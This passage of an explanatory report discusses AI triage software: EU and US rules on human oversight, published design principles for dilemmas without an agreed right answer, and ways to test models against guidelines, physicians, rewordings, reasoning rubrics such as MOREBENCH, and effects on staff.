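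The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for emergency triage, critical infrastructure and other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The amendment mainly changed deadlines and supervision and kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

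Once the rules apply, Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Hospitals and other users will also have duties. The digital rights group Access Now lists these as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in certain cases, transparency towards the people affected. A nurse who sees only a colour and has to phone a doctor to change it could hardly oversee the software in the way Article 14 requires.

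Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. It covers emergency triage but not critical infrastructure, so a household that loses power can't rely on it. It also doesn't give people a right to appeal. The woman's family could find out what part the software played, but they would need other laws to get compensation or have the cutoffs changed.

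In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, health professionals must be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The exemption makes sense for a doctor who has an afternoon to choose a treatment, but a nurse in a crowded emergency department may get a full list of reasons and have no time to read it. Liability for a patient's death is mostly a matter of state malpractice and product liability law, and the exemption doesn't settle it.

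## Design principles and tests for systems without an agreed right answer

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk triage software, but it doesn't specify what the software should do when two defensible choices conflict. Researchers have published several sets of principles for such cases. Most of the principles seem reasonable individually but are hard to follow together.

### What the proposals tell a designer to do

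*DARE*, a 2026 framework by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, addresses decisions whose goals change while people are making them. In one example, city planners must place a limited number of shade trees and water sprays before a heatwave. They start from a temperature map, find a moderately hot district with many isolated residents, and revise what they mean by "vulnerable". The framework's name stands for deliberation, agency, resilience and empathy. People should be able to write their own criteria, and the software should turn these into rules they can inspect and show where the rules contradict each other or lack data. The software may suggest new rules, but people decide whether to adopt them. Empathy means involving the people affected by the decision as well as those who make it.

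In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects to systems that rate each option from several moral viewpoints and combine the ratings. When every option is seriously wrong in some way, careful discussion may change how people understand the situation, so that weights learned beforehand no longer fit. Yaacov proposes a slow system that generates arguments from different moral theories, discards those below a universal moral threshold, and weighs the rest in context. Local customs can affect the weights but not the threshold. The system should also question its own goal. For example, collecting weather data is worthwhile, but not if launching the weather balloon would destroy a village's only clean water whichever site is used.

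In the Agent-Deed-Consequence model for human-AI teams, the software rates a plan on the character it expresses, the act itself and the results, and a person sets the weight of each rating. The model adds the weighted ratings together, so good enough results can make up for almost any act, such as amputating a trapped person's leg without consent.

Hard stops would prevent that kind of exchange. In the review of drone swarms, Longo endorses the CERN ATTRACT Ethical Checklist, which calls for hard stops, checks on where data came from, tests for bias, varied test scenarios and audits throughout a system's life. Longo considers hard stops especially relevant to keeping a system that finds casualties from gradually becoming one that finds targets.

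Longo also warns of "moral deskilling". People develop practical judgement by handling difficult cases, so they may lose it if software regularly takes over those cases, even though they still have to answer for the results. Designers should therefore keep people practising instead of relying on their judgement only in emergencies.

These proposals rest mainly on argument. Yaacov's proposal is conceptual, and Longo describes the design advice as working hypotheses. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara tried part of their method, though not empathy, on about five million bank transactions, of which 0.1% were money laundering. A language model turned one person's rule, to flag money that travels in a circle back to the same account, into a program. The program flagged 1.92% of cases in a fifth of the data. If laundering was about as common in that fifth as in the full data, about 19 in 20 flags must have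 been wrong even if the program caught all the laundering. The trial shows that software can turn a stated criterion into a working rule, but not that this improves anyone's decisions.

Researchers have tried some of the individual ideas with users. The Dutch triage experiments compared ways of dividing cases, and in the simulated fires, people who saw the consequences of each option stepped in more often. The advice on skill has only indirect support. Longo cites research that links passive monitoring to poorer awareness and less readiness to intervene, but neither of these measures moral skill.

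### Where the principles conflict

Deliberation takes time, which a medic may not have. Yaacov proposes having the slow system train a faster one, which would learn to reach similar decisions without repeating all the reasoning. Like a written guideline, the fast system could fail in a situation that nobody considered beforehand, and it might not detect that the situation required deliberation.

Personalisation conflicts with equal treatment. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara want decision-makers to control the criteria and their priorities. That suits a planning team that makes one decision for a whole city. But if two doctors on the same ward set different weights, a patient's chance of a bed depends on who is on shift. A hospital could let a committee change the weights between emergencies and let doctors override them in individual cases if they give a reason. Doctors would have less control,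 but patients would face the same rule on every shift.

Hard stops are difficult to combine with criteria that people can always revise. A ban on taking a ventilator from a patient offers little protection if a doctor can disable the ban during a shortage, which is when the temptation to take one arises. But a ban that nobody can change may be wrong in an unforeseen case. The same committee could be responsible for the bans and review them after each emergency.

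Preserving operators' skill can also conflict with protecting them from overload. Longo describes systems that estimate an operator's workload from brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and take over tasks when the workload gets too high. Workload probably peaks in the hardest cases, so the operator would get less practice with them. Simulation training could replace some of that practice without putting patients at risk.

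### From a principle to a triage display

Designers can't test the popular advice to "make the trade-off visible" until it specifies what should appear on the screen. Longo describes a remote triage display that gives each casualty a category and a single confidence score. The operator sees a decision to approve but not the reasons to doubt it, such as a failed reading or two sensors that disagree.

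In the invented case from earlier, an older and a younger patient both need the last intensive-care bed. A requirement for the display might read as follows, with the older patient's figures first.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What does it show? | Both patients side by side, each with the chance of survival (80% and 60%), the expected years gained (8 and 18) and a range for every estimate. It marks values that the software inferred or could not measure. It offers a third option, drawing lots, and shows no combined score. |
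| When does it appear? | When two rules that the hospital accepts favour different patients, and before anyone assigns the bed. It updates if a bed comes free or a patient's condition changes. |
| Who sees it? | The doctor who decides and the nurse in charge, who can object. Families can ask for a version in plain language. |
| What does each choice give up? | Choosing the older patient gives up ten expected years of life. Choosing the younger gives up 20 percentage points in the chance of saving a life. Drawing lots gives up the assurance of either advantage. |

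The ranges can remove the apparent conflict or add another. If the older patient's chance of survival is 60 to 90% and the younger's is 45 to 75%, the doctor can't be sure that the older patient is more likely to survive, and the display should show this uncertainty.

Chatzimparmpas and Dimara suggest showing a short summary first and the details on request, which would suit a busy ward. They also favour controls that let people change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Those controls belong in the committee's meetings, because a doctor at the bedside could adjust the weights until their preferred patient ranked first.

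The hospital should also decide in advance what would count as failure. Suppose it tests the display with 50 doctors, who have ten seconds to read it. The display fails if more than five of them can't say what their choice gives up, or if they favour whichever patient appears on the left. It also fails if it misses a conflict between accepted rules, or appears so often without one that staff stop reading it. Finally, a patient whose sensor has failed must stay on the screen. (These thresholds are invented, and nobody has tested this display.)

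Even a display that passed would do little good, Longo points out, if the log still recorded only that someone approved a category.

### Agreement with guidelines and experts

The simplest test is whether a system follows the guidelines. This test catches clear errors, such as treating a sprained ankle before a severe wound, but it can't settle cases where the guidelines favour both patients. It can also penalise foresight, as may have happened in the Dutch experiment when participants kept a bed free for someone sicker.

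Testers can also compare the system with an expert. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models available at the time which of two invented patients a doctor should see first. Each model judged 200 pairs three times, then repeated this after seeing how one doctor, Kohane himself, had answered 100 other pairs. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

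| Model | With the doctor, before examples | With the doctor, after | With itself, before | With itself, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

The examples seemed to help one model and make the other two worse, but with only three runs, some of these changes may be noise. Before seeing the examples, the models agreed with the doctor more on pairs the doctor found easy (0.22 to 0.34) than on hard ones (0.01 to 0.11). When the patients came from groups of clearly different severity, Claude agreed with the doctor perfectly. When Kohane then changed the standard so that anyone with eye pain came first, Claude's agreement fell to 0.31, and examples did not raise it.

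Kohane combines the two kinds of agreement in one index:

index = change in agreement with the doctor + change in agreement with itself

GPT-4o scored 0.42 on the index for the first task (0.09 + 0.33). Its score was 1.07, the highest in the study, when it was told to rank patients by the healthy years of life that treatment would save. That instruction made it perfectly consistent, but its agreement with the doctor fell from 0.17 to 0.09. A designer who looked only at the index would have chosen this instruction despite the lower agreement. Kohane allows the two terms to be weighted differently, but no weighting can establish that this doctor's choices were right.

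A single doctor's judgment is a weak standard because doctors disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 language models. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option.

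The researchers therefore tested whether each model's priorities fell within the range of the physicians' own. They labelled each option by whether it promotes or violates four principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice), then used the choices to infer how much weight each physician and model gave each principle. Eight models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than most individual physicians were. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6 to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

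This test allows for disagreement and still identifies outliers, but an outlier could be right. The physicians were also volunteers, recruited mainly through academic hospitals. The labels are uncertain too. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The results for which models differed most from the physicians were more stable.

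Models can agree with the public about how responsible a patient is but disagree about who should get treatment. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has, for example, smoked or drunk heavily. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually preferred to decide at random. Longer reasoning, if anything, strengthened that preference.

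In the earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, models rarely chose a coin flip. The newer cases distinguish patients by blame, so how often a model chooses at random may depend on how the patients differ, though the choice of models may also explain the difference in results. Whether a random choice is an error depends on the standard. It conflicts with majority opinion, but a hospital that forbids staff to consider blame might approve of it, unless continued drinking would also damage the new kidney.

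The choice of test cases also matters. All 11 models in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) ranked justice first, and mostly treated it as equal shares rather than priority for those in greatest need. The models that Chandak and colleagues tested shared no such ranking. A hospital should therefore test a model on cases like its own before drawing conclusions about the model's values.

### Consistency under irrelevant changes

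A system should give the same answer when the same two patients appear in a different order or a nurse describes them in different words. Chandak and colleagues gave each model each dilemma ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. The 2024 models were far less consistent, but they were tested on a different task, so newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

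Rewording the dilemmas changed fewer than 9% of the answers from three models, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the dilemmas word for word. Reversing the morally important sentences changed 23% of the answers. This second test is necessary because a system that ignored the patients' wishes altogether would look very consistent in the first. The 77% of answers that did not change should be examined further, because other facts may have settled those cases or the models may have given too little weight to the reversed ones.

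Deciding which changes are irrelevant can itself be a moral choice. Changing a patient's occupation from librarian to nurse should make no difference under most triage rules, but it could under the Dutch ones, which gave priority to healthcare workers infected on duty. Testers should list the irrelevant changes before they see any results, so that they can't explain away an unwelcome result by reclassifying a change as relevant.

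A consistent system can also be consistently wrong or one-sided. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case, patients across a country will encounter both views, but a model that always sides with the majority removes the minority view from every hospital that uses it. Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models with different priorities, though someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their answers. Varying one model's answers to match the doctors' split would mean treating identical patients differently. It may be better to tell the doctor that colleagues are divided and leave the choice open.

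### Quality of reasoning

When several conclusions are defensible, testers can grade the reasoning instead. *MOREBENCH* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, some in which an AI advises a person and others in which it acts alone. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). In effect, the score is:

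score = 100 × total weight of satisfied criteria / total weight of all criteria

The totals ignore minus signs, and reasoning satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding what it describes. (Read literally, the formula printed in the paper rewards the opposite, but the written description rules this out.) As an invented example, take four criteria for the last-bed case:

- Recognises that the other patient will die (+3).
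- Considers years of life as well as survival (+2).
- Explains how to balance the two (+2).
- Suggests misleading the family (−3).

An answer that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the fourth scores 100 × (3 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 80. But a blank answer would score 30, because it contains no suggestion to mislead anyone.

The 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those for explaining how considerations weigh against each other. They scored between 50% and 54% for identifying what matters, reasoning clearly and helping the user. (The paper's text gives lower averages for some of these, but its results for individual models support the figures here.) The models' scores were almost unrelated to their results in mathematics or coding. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at weighing considerations.

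Experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas to check that the criteria don't favour one conclusion. The two sets scored nearly the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This is reassuring, although a test with 30 dilemmas could miss a moderate bias. The scores also show that good human reasoning earns only slightly more than half the available marks.

The method favours longer answers. In several model families, a smaller model scored higher than the largest, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps. A second version of the score penalises long answers to correct for this. Another language model grades the answers, and its grades sometimes differ from those of human graders. Over half of the experts were from the United States and nearly three quarters were men, so the criteria may leave out considerations that other people would think essential.

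Grading a model's reasoning can't establish that the reasoning produced the decision. For some commercial models, *MOREBENCH* could grade only a summary of the reasoning. Chandak and colleagues found that models' explanations covered 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally, yet the models made the same choice almost every time. A doctor reading such a balanced explanation might think the decision was closer than it was.

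### Effects on the people who use the system

Studies of clinical tools often measure whether people trust the software, rely on it, accept it and perform better with it. Critics object that a tool can do well on all four and still fail to give practitioners what they need. For example, health professionals in the first Dutch trial found it hard to keep an overview, which a question about trust would not have revealed. Trust in the software can also rise simply because its choices match the user's own, as in the DARPA studies.

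Longo makes a similar criticism of studies of drone operators, and wants researchers to measure how well operators interpret a situation, whether they keep their capacity for moral judgement, and how prolonged exposure to casualties affects them. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara find that most visual decision tools work best when people have already settled their criteria, though people often need help deciding what those criteria should be.

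Researchers still need the usual measures, such as how often users ignore correct warnings, because ignoring one can kill a patient. But they should first ask practitioners what makes their decisions difficult, then test whether the tool helps with that. For a triage doctor, the test could be whether they notice a patient the software left out, or can explain a refusal to a family. Patients and relatives should take part in this research too, since a tool can suit the staff and still leave the people it ranks without an explanation.

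Short experiments will miss the loss of skill. A hospital could detect it by having its doctors work through simulated shortages without the software, once before the software is introduced and again a year later. Because the cases have no agreed answer, the hospital would have to assess whether the doctors still noticed what was at stake and could give reasons for their choices, not just which choices they made. The philosophers' criteria assess language models in much the same way.
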